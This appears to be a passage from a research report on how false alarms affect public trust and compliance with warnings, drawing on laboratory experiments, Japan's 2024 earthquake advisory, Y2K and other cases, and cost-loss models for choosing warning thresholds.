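| Taking the risk instead of paying 75 (status quo) | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Taking the risk instead of paying 25 (siren) | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Paying 25 (status quo) | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |

When protection was expensive, players who saw the probability of a loss were 26 points more likely to buy it when they should than players who saw only advice. When protection was cheap, most players bought it anyway, and advice did nine points better than the probability. Giving both was never more than six points worse than giving the better of the two. Warners therefore have the most to gain from stating the probability when they ask people to do something costly and unusual.

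Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of plain advice to a cry-wolf effect. They found that each wrong forecast made a player less likely to take siren actions later, especially if the player saw only advice. Their estimates imply that if such a player follows the advice 62% of the time, ten more wrong forecasts would cut this to about 39%. For a player who saw the odds and followed them 88% of the time, the same ten errors would cut it to about 81%.

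These falls are large, but they are poor evidence for the cry-wolf effect as this report defines it, because Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast, including missed events. Their figures imply that the chance of a loss was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If so, a player facing the 75-token price would have seen about 31 wrong forecasts in 100 rounds, about 3 of them false alarms and 28 of them losses without a warning. At the 25-token price the proportions would have been reversed, but there the siren action was to go without protection. Neither game therefore shows how false alarms alone affect people's willingness to protect themselves.

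The gap between advice and odds may have another cause. In a fuller version of the analysis, players who saw only advice took the siren action less often, regardless of how many wrong forecasts they had seen. Players who see an 88% chance of losing 100 tokens can check for themselves that it makes sense to pay 75, while players who are only advised to pay have to take the adviser's word for it.

In a follow-up at another university, Bolton and Katok told some players how the advice was worked out. This did not make players follow the advice significantly more often, but it reduced the estimated harm from each wrong forecast by about 40%. Stating the odds reduced that harm by about 64%, and doing both brought no further gain. Breznitz's explanation of a cancelled shock did not restore credibility, but he gave it after the event. Explaining the method beforehand seems to help a little, though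 less than stating the odds.

### Ten seasons of forecasts

Only one of these experiments varied false alarms and missed events separately. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) recruited 2,000 UK residents online. In each of ten seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the climate was extreme and they had no protection. They saw a forecast giving the chance of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more. They then stated the most they would pay for protection, and found out whether the season had been extreme.

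At the end, the computer chose one season to count and set a random price for protection between 0 and 500 points. Participants who had offered at least that much bought protection at that price, and the others went without. This rule gives people no reason to offer more or less than they think protection is worth.

For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, which gave false alarms in 13% of seasons. A second group saw exaggerated forecasts, which gave false alarms in 48% of seasons. A third group saw forecasts that understated the danger and missed events in 47% of seasons. In the tenth season, all three groups saw accurate forecasts without being told so.

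| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | Average offer after a warning in season 10 | Average offer without a warning in season 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed events | 349 | 202 |

After a warning, the group with many false alarms (a FAR of 58%) offered 25 points less for protection than the group with accurate forecasts (a FAR of about 25%). Every price was equally likely, so an offer of 330 would have bought protection 66% of the time and an offer of 305, 61%. Compliance was therefore about five percentage points lower in the group with many false alarms. Applying Trainor's estimate for tornado warnings to the same gap in FAR would give a difference of about 15 percentage points.

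The false alarms did not change what people offered when there was no warning, so they reduced compliance but not reliance. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced both. Missed events made people offer more whether or not there was a warning, which agrees with what Kotani and colleagues suggested about floods that came without a warning.

Participants had good reason to discount these warnings more than they did. In the group with many false alarms, the stated chance of an extreme season averaged about 70%, but one followed only about 43% of the time. If people had fully learned this and cared only about their average winnings, they would have offered about 217 points. They offered 305, perhaps because nine seasons were too few to learn from, or because, as Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found, offers depended more on the stated chance than on the history of errors.

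False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer by about as much as those in the last three, so their effect did not fade during the experiment. But the ten seasons took about ten minutes, which is too short to tell whether the effect would last for years. Missed events had more influence if they were recent.

This five-point fall is the only one that can be read directly from the researchers' figures. LeClerc's compliance scores are ratios, so they do not convert neatly into percentage points. The largest drop that false alarms could explain is from 1.23 to 1.06, among students who saw the chance of frost. Nobody can follow advice more than 100% of the time, so this fall was at most about 14 points if the control group would have agreed with both versions of the aid equally often. No other comparison in these experiments shows a larger fall that is clearly due to false alarms.

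### Is it worse to change a forecast or to be wrong?

People who issue a warning and then learn that the danger is receding must decide whether to revise it. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned of historic winds for that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately lower the forecast. The winds were not extreme, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

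Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, describe how forecasters can lose trust by trying to be consistent. Their three experiments, with 692 students in total, tested whether inconsistency or inaccuracy reduces trust more. The students saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for Wednesday's snowfall and advised schools whether to close. After seeing how much snow fell, they rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

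In the three experiments, a wrong forecast on Tuesday lowered trust by 0.42, 0.39 and 0.45 points. Changing the forecast between Monday and Tuesday lowered it by 0.14, 0.20 and 0.35 points. The largest drop from a change came in the third experiment, where every change crossed the six-inch line at which schools should close, so a change that reverses the advice probably lowers trust more than one that only adjusts the numbers.

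The most useful comparison for forecasters is between changing to a correct forecast and sticking with a wrong one. Students trusted the corrected forecasts more in all three experiments, although the difference in the third was small enough to be due to chance. They also gave the newer forecast far more weight when estimating the snowfall. Revisions made them more cautious. When the latest forecast was four inches, below the line for closing schools, they closed them 23% of the time if the forecast had changed since Monday and 9% if it had not.

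In a later experiment, revising forecasts did not reduce trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, showed 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts, most of them taken unchanged from a real snowstorm. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%, while each inch of revision reduced those odds by about 8%. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that revisions alerted students to the uncertainty. But because most of the forecasts came from a real storm, those with larger revisions may have differed from those with smaller ones in other ways. The earlier experiments had matched their forecasts closely.

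Disagreement between sources also seems to do little harm. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn gave students snow forecasts from two sources at once. According to Burgeno and Joslyn, errors lowered trust in that experiment but disagreement did not, and students became more cautious when the sources disagreed.

All these experiments concern revisions made before anyone knows the outcome. A government that withdraws a precaution after months is in a different position, because people have already borne its burden.

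### When stating the odds does not help

In most of these experiments, people did better with the odds, but there were two exceptions.

Stating the odds can discourage people from taking a worthwhile precaution against an unlikely danger. In earlier versions of the salting task, the penalty was $6,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached about 17%. Between 17% and 23%, students who saw the chance of frost salted less often than students who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance seems too small to act on until people compare the cost of the precaution with the loss it could prevent. Many precautions against rare disasters, and most precautionary triggers, are also worthwhile at low odds. For these, it may be better to give the odds together with advice and explain why such a small chance is enough to justify acting.

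The odds may also have to be accurate to improve trust. In the first of their 2020 experiments, Burgeno and Joslyn gave half of the students the chance of six or more inches of snow, which ranged from 30% to 60%. But that much snow fell half the time whatever the forecast said, and the percentages did not improve trust. In the 2023 experiment they adjusted the percentages to match the outcomes. The students who saw them trusted the forecasts more, made better decisions, and lost less trust when a forecast was wrong. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so they don't prove that accuracy explains the different results, and the UK participants kept responding to exaggerated percentages through all ten seasons. Still, forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts to see whether events with a stated 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and nobody can do this for a first warning about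 a new danger.

### How far the results travel

The stakes in these experiments were small. Students in the salting task played for a few dollars, and Bolton and Katok's players earned about $17 for 45 minutes. Ignoring a real warning can be fatal, which should make people slower to give up on warnings than they are in a game. But real precautions can also cost far more, and people who have lost a week's wages may react more strongly than students who have lost 1,000 imaginary dollars.

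Participants also made up to 130 decisions in one sitting and saw the outcome of each immediately. This let them learn the warnings' record quickly, which residents in the tornado surveys clearly had not done, and it probably makes the effect of false alarms larger than it would be outside the laboratory.

The warnings in these experiments came from a computer program, an unnamed forecast model and invented weather companies, so participants had no reason to feel anything about the source. Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish trust based on a forecaster's past performance from trust based on the forecaster's intentions, and they measured only the first kind. People also judge a government by its motives. If they suspected that officials had exaggerated a danger for political reasons, one false alarm could do more damage than we would expect from any of these experiments.

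Most participants were students, and those in the salting and snow experiments averaged about 19 years old. Bolton and Katok found the same pattern at universities in the rural north-east of the United States and in a Texan city, but both groups mostly studied business or engineering. The British sample was more varied, and the effect there was small but real. *Weathering Climate Change* reports experimental games with farmers, who depend on the weather for their income. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were less willing to pay for a real forecast service, which suggests the effect is not limited to students.

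None of the experiments compared people who had seen one false alarm with people who had seen none. Even the accurate forecasts in the British experiment produced false alarms in 13% of seasons, and the lowest FAR in the salting task was 53%. The nearest evidence about early errors is from one of LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, in which about 60% of the advice to salt was false. On average, students followed the aid for only three nights before they stopped. They were risking only play money, and every aid they used went on to give dozens more warnings, so they could easily drop the advice and take it up again later.

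## What happened when governments took costly precautions that proved unnecessary?

Critics usually accused the government of overreacting, but it is much less clear whether the public became less willing to cooperate. Researchers seldom asked people the same questions before and after a precaution, so the claim that a government "lost credibility" is often only a commentator's judgement. The best measurements come from Japan, where the authorities warned in August 2024 that a great earthquake had become more likely, and none came. Afterwards, about three-quarters of people surveyed in the area still wanted such warnings, but for most precautions, fewer people than before said they would take them next time.

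These cases resemble the early steps of an escalation ladder more than tornado sirens do, because officials acted on weak evidence and everyone could see the disruption.

### Four older cases

In 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to give off steam and ash. Scientists argued in public about whether molten rock was rising, and the authorities ordered tens of thousands of people to leave their homes, many of them for months. The large eruption they feared never came. Commentators often cite the evacuation as a costly false alarm, but there do not seem to be surveys of islanders' trust before and after it. Even with such surveys, it would be hard to tell whether any loss of trust came from the false alarm or from the experts' public disagreement.

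Many volcanic precautions cost far less than that. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, estimated how much computer forecasts could have saved at several volcanoes if the authorities had acted on them. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, losses would have been about 90% lower despite 40 false alarms, because each alarm would only have closed the trails and the summit temporarily. But the estimate covers only short-term disruption and the losses from eruptions, and leaves out any fall in compliance, such as hikers ignoring closures after repeated false alarms. Ardid and colleagues favour more cautious thresholds only if the authorities can keep the public's trust.

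In 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Tens of millions of people got the vaccine, but the virus did not spread beyond the base. The government stopped the programme when some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis.

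Commentators have said that the episode made Americans distrust later vaccination campaigns. It may have, but the vaccine itself was suspected of harming people, so someone could believe the next warning about a disease and still refuse the vaccine for fear of side effects. Whenever a precaution itself causes harm, a later drop in compliance is not necessarily a cry-wolf effect.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, after a new H1N1 virus had spread to many countries. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine and left much of it unused. Most people who caught the virus had only a mild illness, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating. There was a pandemic, but WHO's declaration was about how far the virus had spread, and many people took it to be about how deadly the virus was. On the spectrum that Barnes and colleagues proposed for weather warnings,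 this was an event weaker than the public expected rather than a warning with no event.

Outside experts then reviewed WHO's handling of the pandemic, but a review of officials' conduct cannot show whether the public will believe the next declaration. People in some countries, including France, did become more reluctant to be vaccinated around the time of the 2009 campaign. Again, there were two possible reasons, because many people doubted both that the new vaccine was safe and that they needed it.

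From 2002 to 2011, the US government published a five-colour terrorism alert level, from green for the lowest risk to red for the highest. It kept the level at yellow or orange nearly all the time and never lowered it to blue or green. The alerts had no end date and gave the public little idea of what to do, so nobody could say when one had proved false. A month without an attack could mean there had been no plot, or that the police had stopped one. Critics said people had stopped paying attention, which is plausible, but there was no earlier alert system to compare it with. The system that replaced the colours put an end date on each alert.

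### Japan's earthquake advisory

The Nankai Trough is a plate boundary off Japan's Pacific coast where great earthquakes have struck roughly every 100 to 150 years. Japan's system for warning about them grew out of the 2011 disaster, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck two days before the magnitude 9.0 one. Yasumoto (2026) explains in *Residents' Reactions to the Nankai Trough Earthquake Advisory of August 2024* that officials afterward decided to tell the public when an earthquake of about magnitude 7 had made a much larger one more likely.

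The system has two grades of alert, the advisory and the more serious warning. In 2024, officials put the chance of a great earthquake within a week at about 0.4% after an advisory and about 7% after a warning, compared with about 0.1% in an ordinary week. About 249 of every 250 advisories and 93% of warnings should therefore be false alarms, in the sense that no great earthquake follows within the week. The government had said in advance that alerts of both grades would nearly always prove unnecessary.

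Japan issued its first Nankai Trough Earthquake Advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki, in the south-west of the country, at 4:42 p.m. Morikubo, a Cabinet Office official, writes in *The Government's Response to the Nankai Trough Earthquake Advisory* that an expert panel met at 5:30 p.m. and the advisory came out at 7:15 p.m. It covered 707 municipalities in 29 of Japan's 47 prefectures (Japan Times, 2024). The government asked people to go on with their daily lives while rechecking their preparations for an earthquake. It ended the call for special caution at 5 p.m. on 15 August, after the week its rules prescribed.

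Many people were confused by advice to worry and carry on as normal. Ohtani and Hayashi report in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* that some authorities closed beaches, railways cancelled or slowed some trains, travellers cancelled bookings, and some shops sold out of water and emergency supplies. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. Jiji Press reports in *12% of Municipalities Unaware of System* that more than 60% of municipalities said they had been confused about how to respond.

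There is no reliable total for the cost. Ohtani and Hayashi call for a study of the losses to tourism and other businesses, which were probably large in places because the advisory came during the summer holidays. In *Residents' Responses to the Nankai Trough Earthquake Advisory*, Sekiya, a disaster researcher at the University of Tokyo, thinks officials had planned for an ordinary working week and should have planned for the beach season. He also blames the word *chūi* in the advisory's name. The word is mild in a weather advisory but serious in the legal phrase for a duty of care, so a company left to decide for itself would naturally act on the more serious meaning to be safe.

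### What people did during the week

Sekiya surveyed 9,400 people across Japan online between 9 and 11 August, while the advisory was still in force. In the area it covered, 83% had heard of it, and 76% of those people thought an earthquake would strike where they lived. Most of them did very little. About 21% checked their food and water, 9% checked that their furniture would not topple, 6% checked where to go in a tsunami, 2% changed travel or leisure plans, 1% left home, and a fifth took no action.

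Sekiya concluded that officials had worded the advisory too weakly because they feared causing panic, and that they should have urged residents to do more. Resorts complained that the government had overreacted, while most households barely reacted. Public disruption is therefore a poor measure of how individuals respond, since one decision to close a beach affects thousands of people who might have gone swimming.

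The advisory also did little to persuade people to start preparing. In Yasumoto's *Residents' Responses to the Nankai Trough Earthquake Advisory, Follow-up Survey*, conducted in November 2024, 3,852 people who had heard the advisory said their furniture had not been secured beforehand, and only 2.4% of them had secured any since. People whose furniture was already secured were far more likely to check it.

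An advisory could be worthwhile even at such low odds. *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes*, published by Nippon.com, gives a worst-case projection of 298,000 deaths for a great Nankai earthquake. Tsunamis would cause more than 200,000 of them if few people evacuated early, but about 90,000 if many did. If an advisory achieved that whole reduction, a 0.4% chance of saving 110,000 lives would equal about 440 lives saved on average. The true benefit in 2024 must have been far smaller, because few people changed their behaviour and most great earthquakes would not be the worst case. Sekiya makes a similar argument.

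### Would people respond again?

Ohtani and Hayashi can say more about this than most researchers because they surveyed people both before and after the advisory. They ran the first survey, described in *Public Recognition of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Information (Extra)*, in July 2023, a year before the first advisory. They repeated most of the questions between 20 and 22 August 2024, just after the advisory ended. Each survey had 2,800 respondents in seven prefectures in or near the danger area.

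| | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the system well or had heard it explained | 45% | 77% |
| Thought an advisory meant at least a 50% chance of a great earthquake within a week | 62% | 30% |
| Kept drinking water for a disaster | 53% | 65% |
| Had an emergency bag ready | 37% | 47% |
| Had secured furniture against toppling | 33% | 37% |

After the false alarm, the share of people who thought an advisory meant at least a 50% chance of a great earthquake halved. The official estimate was 0.4%, so people had greatly overestimated the danger, and the false alarm seems to have brought them closer to the truth. Even afterwards, 30% of people put the chance at more than a hundred times the official figure. If researchers had asked only whether people believed in the danger, the drop would have looked like a severe cry-wolf effect.

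A quiet week after an advisory should affect people differently depending on what odds they thought it implied. Suppose someone thinks an advisory is equally likely to mean a 50% chance or a 0.4% chance. After one quiet week, she should think the 50% figure only about one-third likely. Someone who already believed the official estimate of 0.4% should hardly change her mind, because that estimate already made a quiet week 99.6% likely. A false alarm therefore does the most damage when people have understood the warning as a prediction. Stating the odds clearly at the start should protect a warner's credibility better than explaining them afterwards, which agrees with the experiments by Bolton and Katok.

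The quiet week may not have caused the change in belief. Ohtani and Hayashi asked people in late August what they had thought when they first heard the advisory, and they suspect that some respondents instead gave the opinion they held after nothing had happened. Sekiya surveyed people before the week was over. Of those who gave a figure, 46% put the chance of a great earthquake at 50% or more. That share lies between those of July 2023 and late August 2024, though the samples and wording differ. News coverage of the real odds could therefore have caused some of the fall before the week ended.

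The evidence about what people would do next time is less encouraging. Ohtani and Hayashi asked people what they would do if officials put the chance of a great earthquake at 80%, 50%, 25%, 10%, 1% or 0.1%. For most precautions, such as buying food, sleeping in a safer part of the house or going to a shelter, noticeably fewer people than in 2023 said they would act, whatever the probability. The exception was checking the emergency bag, which more people said they would do. Ohtani and Hayashi conclude that people may do less in response to the next advisory.

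This is the closest thing to a measured loss of credibility in any of these cases, but it does not clearly show that people had become complacent. At the low probabilities at which the government issues advisories, the share who said they would do nothing fell by nearly ten points. People may have learned which response the government wanted. Officials had asked them to check their emergency supplies but not to move to shelters, so people who planned only to check their supplies were following instructions.

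Other differences between the surveys complicate the comparison. The Noto Peninsula earthquake struck central Japan on 1 January 2024, between the two surveys, and could account for some of the extra water and emergency bags. Ohtani and Hayashi also excluded from the second survey people who had not known about the advisory. These people were probably among the least interested in disasters, so leaving them out would tend to raise measured preparedness and lower the share who would do nothing. The exclusion would not easily explain the drop in the other intended precautions, so that drop is the more convincing result.

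In November, Yasumoto asked a different question and seemed to get the opposite answer. In the area the advisory had covered, 51% said they would change or cancel a trip next time, whereas only 38% of the 298 people there who had heard the advisory and had a trip planned that week had done so. Similarly, 29% said they would buy water next time, while 19% of those who had heard the advisory said they had bought some in August. But these are only intentions. In 2023, nearly 60% of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents said they would check their emergency bags if there were an 80% chance of a great earthquake, but only about a quarter did so in the real advisory, when the chance was 0.4%. Comparing intentions with earlier intentions is fairer than comparing them with actions, so the drop that Ohtani and Hayashi found deserves more weight.

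People supported the advisories much more firmly than they planned to act on them. In the August survey, 32% wanted the government to issue the next one in the same way, 42% wanted it to explain the advisory better beforehand, 20% wanted advisories only when an earthquake was more likely, and 5% wanted none. Sekiya had asked a similar question during the week itself, letting people choose several statements. About 40% of those in the affected area agreed that officials should publish such information even if it turned out to be a *karaburi* (a swing and a miss). Only 11% said officials should not publish low-probability information.

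Ohtani and Hayashi warn against reading too much into this support. More than half of their respondents had stopped feeling any heightened danger within three days, if they had felt it at all, and most had probably lost nothing, which made it easier to approve of the precautions. A survey of hotel owners in beach resorts might have given a very different result, and the government would need their cooperation if it wanted to close the beaches again. Public support for a safeguard on AI research could be misleading in the same way, because a few companies would bear nearly all of the burden.

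The announcement that the advisory had ended does not seem to have persuaded people that the danger was over. Yasumoto found that, among people in the area who had heard the announcement, 41% felt relieved and 29% were uneasy about whether it was safe to relax. Only 4% thought they no longer needed to prepare for an earthquake. A fifth of those who remembered the advisory had not heard that it had ended.

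### Repeated advisories in the north

Northern Japan has a similar system. Officials issued its first advisory in December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and its second in April 2026, after one of magnitude 7.7. According to *Earthquake Advisory* (2026), published by Nippon.com, an advisory means that the chance of a great earthquake within a week has risen from about 0.1% to 1%. No great earthquake followed either advisory. When the April advisory ended, an official told reporters that a major earthquake could still occur, as Jiji Press reported in *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*.

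Rikuzentakata, a coastal city that the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed residents after both advisories. The local newspaper Tohkai Shimpo described the results in *Awareness Rises to 58%* (2026). In the second survey, 58% said they had known about the system before the April advisory, up 19 points from the first, and 90% thought the advisories were still necessary. Yet 31% took no precautions in April, and only six people used the shelter that the city opened on the first night. The city sent its questionnaire to 1,000 people and 47% replied. If people who ignore advisories are also less likely to answer questionnaires, the true share who took no precautions may well be higher.

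The city's disaster chief, Yoshio Nakamura, expects people to get used to the advisories if nothing happens after them. He told the newspaper that he is watching whether people get into the habit of checking their supplies each time or of assuming they don't need to do anything. Two advisories are too few to tell. With a 1% chance of a great earthquake after each advisory, there is a 90% chance that ten in a row will pass without one. If officials issued two a year, a great earthquake would follow an advisory once every fifty years on average. A habit of checking an emergency bag could last that long because it takes a few minutes, but a habit of closing beaches probably could not.

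Officials may also have to correct the odds they announce. In March 2026, the government more than doubled its estimate for the Nankai advisory, a chance it had described to the public as tiny, from about 0.4% to 1%. It also raised the estimate for the higher-grade warning from about 7% to 10%. Both changes came after it included more historical earthquakes, according to Sing Tao Headline (2026), a Hong Kong news site. The quiet week in 2024 had little to do with the revision, and it would have been a mistake to lower the estimate because of that week.

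### The year 2000 problem

A quiet outcome is harder to interpret when, as with quarantine, the precaution can itself reduce the danger. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could not tell 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily in the late 1990s on finding and repairing them. When 1 January 2000 brought few serious failures, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. This is the prevention paradox, in which a precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed. (Epidemiologists also use the term for a measure that does a population much good but offers each person in it very little.)

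Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would fail badly, and a 90% chance that repairs would prevent those failures. After a quiet New Year, she should still put the chance that the danger had been real at about 47%. Her estimate should barely change because she would expect a quiet night whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed. If nobody had repaired anything, a quiet night would have shown that the danger was not real.

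The paradox does not prove that all the repairs were worthwhile. Sceptics point out that some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that companies had repaired for customers elsewhere. Comparing countries that took more precautions with those that took fewer is the right way to test whether the repairs were worthwhile, but it works badly when one country's repairs also protect others.

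People still cite Y2K in arguments about new dangers. A column on superintelligent AI in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, refers to the "Y2K scare" and argues that apocalyptic predictions made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control. It also says that the problem required a great deal of repair, testing and coordination. A danger can be both real and badly described, but readers who remember only the word "scare" will take Y2K as a precedent for doing nothing. The loss of credibility is again a matter of impression, because there does not seem to be a survey comparing trust in technical warnings before and after 1 January 2000.

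Engineers did have better evidence than the outcome. Before the date, they could set a computer's clock forward, watch which programs failed, and list the faults. The list could show that a danger was real before anyone suffered it, and also where repairs had been a waste of money.

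## How many false alarms should a warner accept?

A warner should accept more false alarms as long as the extra warnings prevent more harm than they cause. For a deadly hazard and an easy precaution, this can mean that most warnings are false. The risk of losing credibility is a reason to warn less often only if false alarms make people much less likely to respond. In the example below, false alarms would have to cut compliance by about a third before issuing fewer warnings became the better choice. Most measured drops in compliance are smaller, though one estimate for tornado sheltering is larger.

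### When is a precaution worth taking?

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the hazard came. People who take the precaution pay C whether or not the hazard comes. If the hazard has probability p, people who don't take the precaution lose pL on average. Under the cost-loss rule, the precaution is worth taking if pL is greater than C, which means that p is greater than C/L.

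L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If moving furniture upstairs costs $100 and would halve $10,000 of flood damage, L is $5,000, so moving the furniture is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 2%.

Even a warning with a FAR of 73% justifies any precaution that costs less than 27% of the loss it would prevent. Sheltering in a basement for a few minutes is easily worth it. But suppose shutting down a factory would cost $30,000 and prevent $100,000 of damage to its machines if the hazard struck, and the workers are safe either way. The manager should keep the factory running, even if he trusts the forecasters completely, because shutting down would prevent only $27,000 of damage on average.

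Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, responding costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. C/L is 10%, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even if up to nine shouts in ten are false. The villagers gave up when about two shouts in three had been false. If the record was a fair guide, the next shout still had a one-in-three chance of being true, so they should have kept coming. This defence assumes the boy was an honest forecaster, though, and villagers who thought he was lying for fun had good reason to put the chance much lower.

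### A strict warner and a sensitive one

People can use the cost-loss rule to decide when to respond to a warning, but a warner also has to consider how warnings affect later responses. Suppose again that a hazard strikes in 20 of 1,000 weeks, and that a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. A sensitive warner issues warnings on weaker evidence than a strict warner does.

| | Strict | Sensitive |
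|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Hits | 12 | 18 |
| Missed events | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 9.8 | 49 |
| FAR | 45% | 73% |
| Total cost if everyone complies | 822 | 267 |

If nobody ever responded, the 20 hazards would cost 2,000. Acting on all of the strict warner's 21.8 warnings would cost 21.8 in precautions and prevent a loss of 1,200, a net saving of 1,178. If people act on a share q of the warnings, the expected cost is 2,000 − 1,178q with the strict warner and 2,000 − 1,733q with the sensitive warner.

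If compliance is the same for both, the sensitive warner does better. The strict warner does better only if the extra false alarms cut the sensitive warner's compliance by more than 32%, to less than 68% (1,178 ÷ 1,733) of the strict warner's. For example, if people act on 60% of the strict warner's warnings, the sensitive warner does better as long as people act on more than about 41% of hers.

The limit depends on how costly the precaution is.

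| Loss prevented ÷ cost of precaution | Fall in compliance at which the two warners do equally well |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 33% |

When the precaution costs very little, the comparison depends almost entirely on how many hazards people protect themselves against. The limit on the fall is then one minus the ratio of the two detection probabilities (60% ÷ 90%), which is one third. The limit would be much lower for a warner who detected only slightly more hazards than the strict one. With a detection probability of 66%, for example, she would do worse than the strict warner if the fall exceeded about 9%, even if the precaution cost nothing.

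When the precaution is expensive, the strict warner can do better even if false alarms don't damage credibility. The sensitive warner issues about 45 more warnings than the strict one and detects six more hazards, so only 13% of the extra warnings are correct. They are not worth issuing if the precaution costs more than 13% of the loss it prevents. A warner considering a lower threshold should therefore look at the share of extra warnings that would be correct, not the share for all warnings, which is 27% for the sensitive warner.

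### Does compliance fall that far?

The sensitive warner's FAR is 28 points higher than the strict warner's, a gap large enough to compare with the surveys and experiments. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) cites another survey, in which Jauernic and van den Broeke asked 640 undergraduates about tornado warnings. The odds that a student would shelter fell by nearly 1% for each extra point in the FAR the student perceived.

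In the table below, the survey rows start from an assumed compliance of 60% and apply each estimate to the 28-point gap. The experiment rows show the falls researchers measured.

| Evidence | Change in compliance | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, survey | No clear change | None |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, experiment | 66% to 61% | 8% |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke, survey | 60% to 53% | 12% |
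| LeClerc, experiment | Score of 1.23 to 1.06 | 14% at most |
| Trainor and colleagues, any protective action | 60% to 46% | 23% |
| Trainor and colleagues, sheltering instead of doing nothing | 60% to 27% | 55% |

All but one of these falls are below 32%. The experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues is the closest match, because their groups' FARs differed by 33 points and they changed false alarms separately from missed events. LeClerc's gap in FAR was only eight points, although the number of false alarms doubled.

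Trainor's estimate for sheltering would reverse the result, and so would the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for any action, which implies a fall of 39%. These figures deserve less weight than the others because they are based on few counties, but they still matter because sheltering is the response that saves lives.

Bolton and Katok estimate that compliance among players who saw only advice falls by a relative 37% after ten more wrong forecasts, which is also above the limit. But their wrong forecasts include missed events, and the strict warner misses four times as many events as the sensitive one. If missed events also lower compliance, the strict warner loses some of the credibility gained by avoiding false alarms.

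The limit is lower if a false alarm about one hazard makes people doubt warnings about another. Suppose the same agency also warns about a different hazard, and those warnings would save 1,733 if everyone complied. If compliance falls equally for both kinds of warning, the sensitive policy stops being worthwhile once the fall reaches 16%, half the previous limit. Breznitz found that a cancelled threat damaged the credibility of a similar threat more than that of a different one, which suggests that the limit would be between 16% and 32%.

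### Choosing a threshold

Roulston and Smith added compliance to the cost-loss model to find the best threshold, the probability at which a forecaster should issue a warning. If compliance doesn't depend on the threshold, the best threshold is C/L. They then considered what happens if people respond less when more warnings prove false.

In the simplest version, forecasts are accurate and every probability from 0% to 100% is equally common. Roulston and Smith assumed that compliance equals the threshold, so people act on 30% of warnings if the forecaster warns at a 30% chance and on 90% if she warns at a 90% chance. With a threshold of w, she warns of a share 1 − w² of the events. The share of events that people protect themselves against is therefore w(1 − w²), which is largest when w is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%. A forecaster who used this threshold would not warn of a 50% chance of disaster,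 even if the precaution cost almost nothing.

Roulston and Smith noted that 58% was close to the 60% threshold Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. That threshold seemed too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule, since severe weather can do far more damage than most precautions cost. They suggested that poor compliance might justify it.

But the result comes from an unmeasured assumption that compliance falls steeply as false alarms increase. In this model, lowering the threshold from 58% to 20% would raise the FAR from 21% to 40% and reduce compliance from 58% to 20%. Trainor's estimate for any protective action implies that compliance would drop only to about 48%.

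Roulston and Smith also tried a more flexible formula, in which compliance is w raised to the power λ (lambda). If λ is 0, everyone always complies, and people become less tolerant of false alarms as λ increases. They found that a forecaster gains most from raising the threshold when people are moderately intolerant. With a C/L of 1% and λ of about 0.2, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half, because compliance rises from 40% to 79% while the forecaster still detects 91% of events.

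The gain is much smaller for rare events, because forecasters seldom have enough evidence to state a high probability. A forecaster who waits for 60% will give no warning of most of them. Roulston and Smith estimated that the Met Office's threshold would be best for extreme weather only if λ were about 3 or more. With λ at 3, only 22% of people would act on a warning even at a 60% threshold, and 3% would at a 30% threshold. No survey has found the public nearly that intolerant of false alarms. Even if people were, raising the threshold would cut the expected cost by less than 5%.

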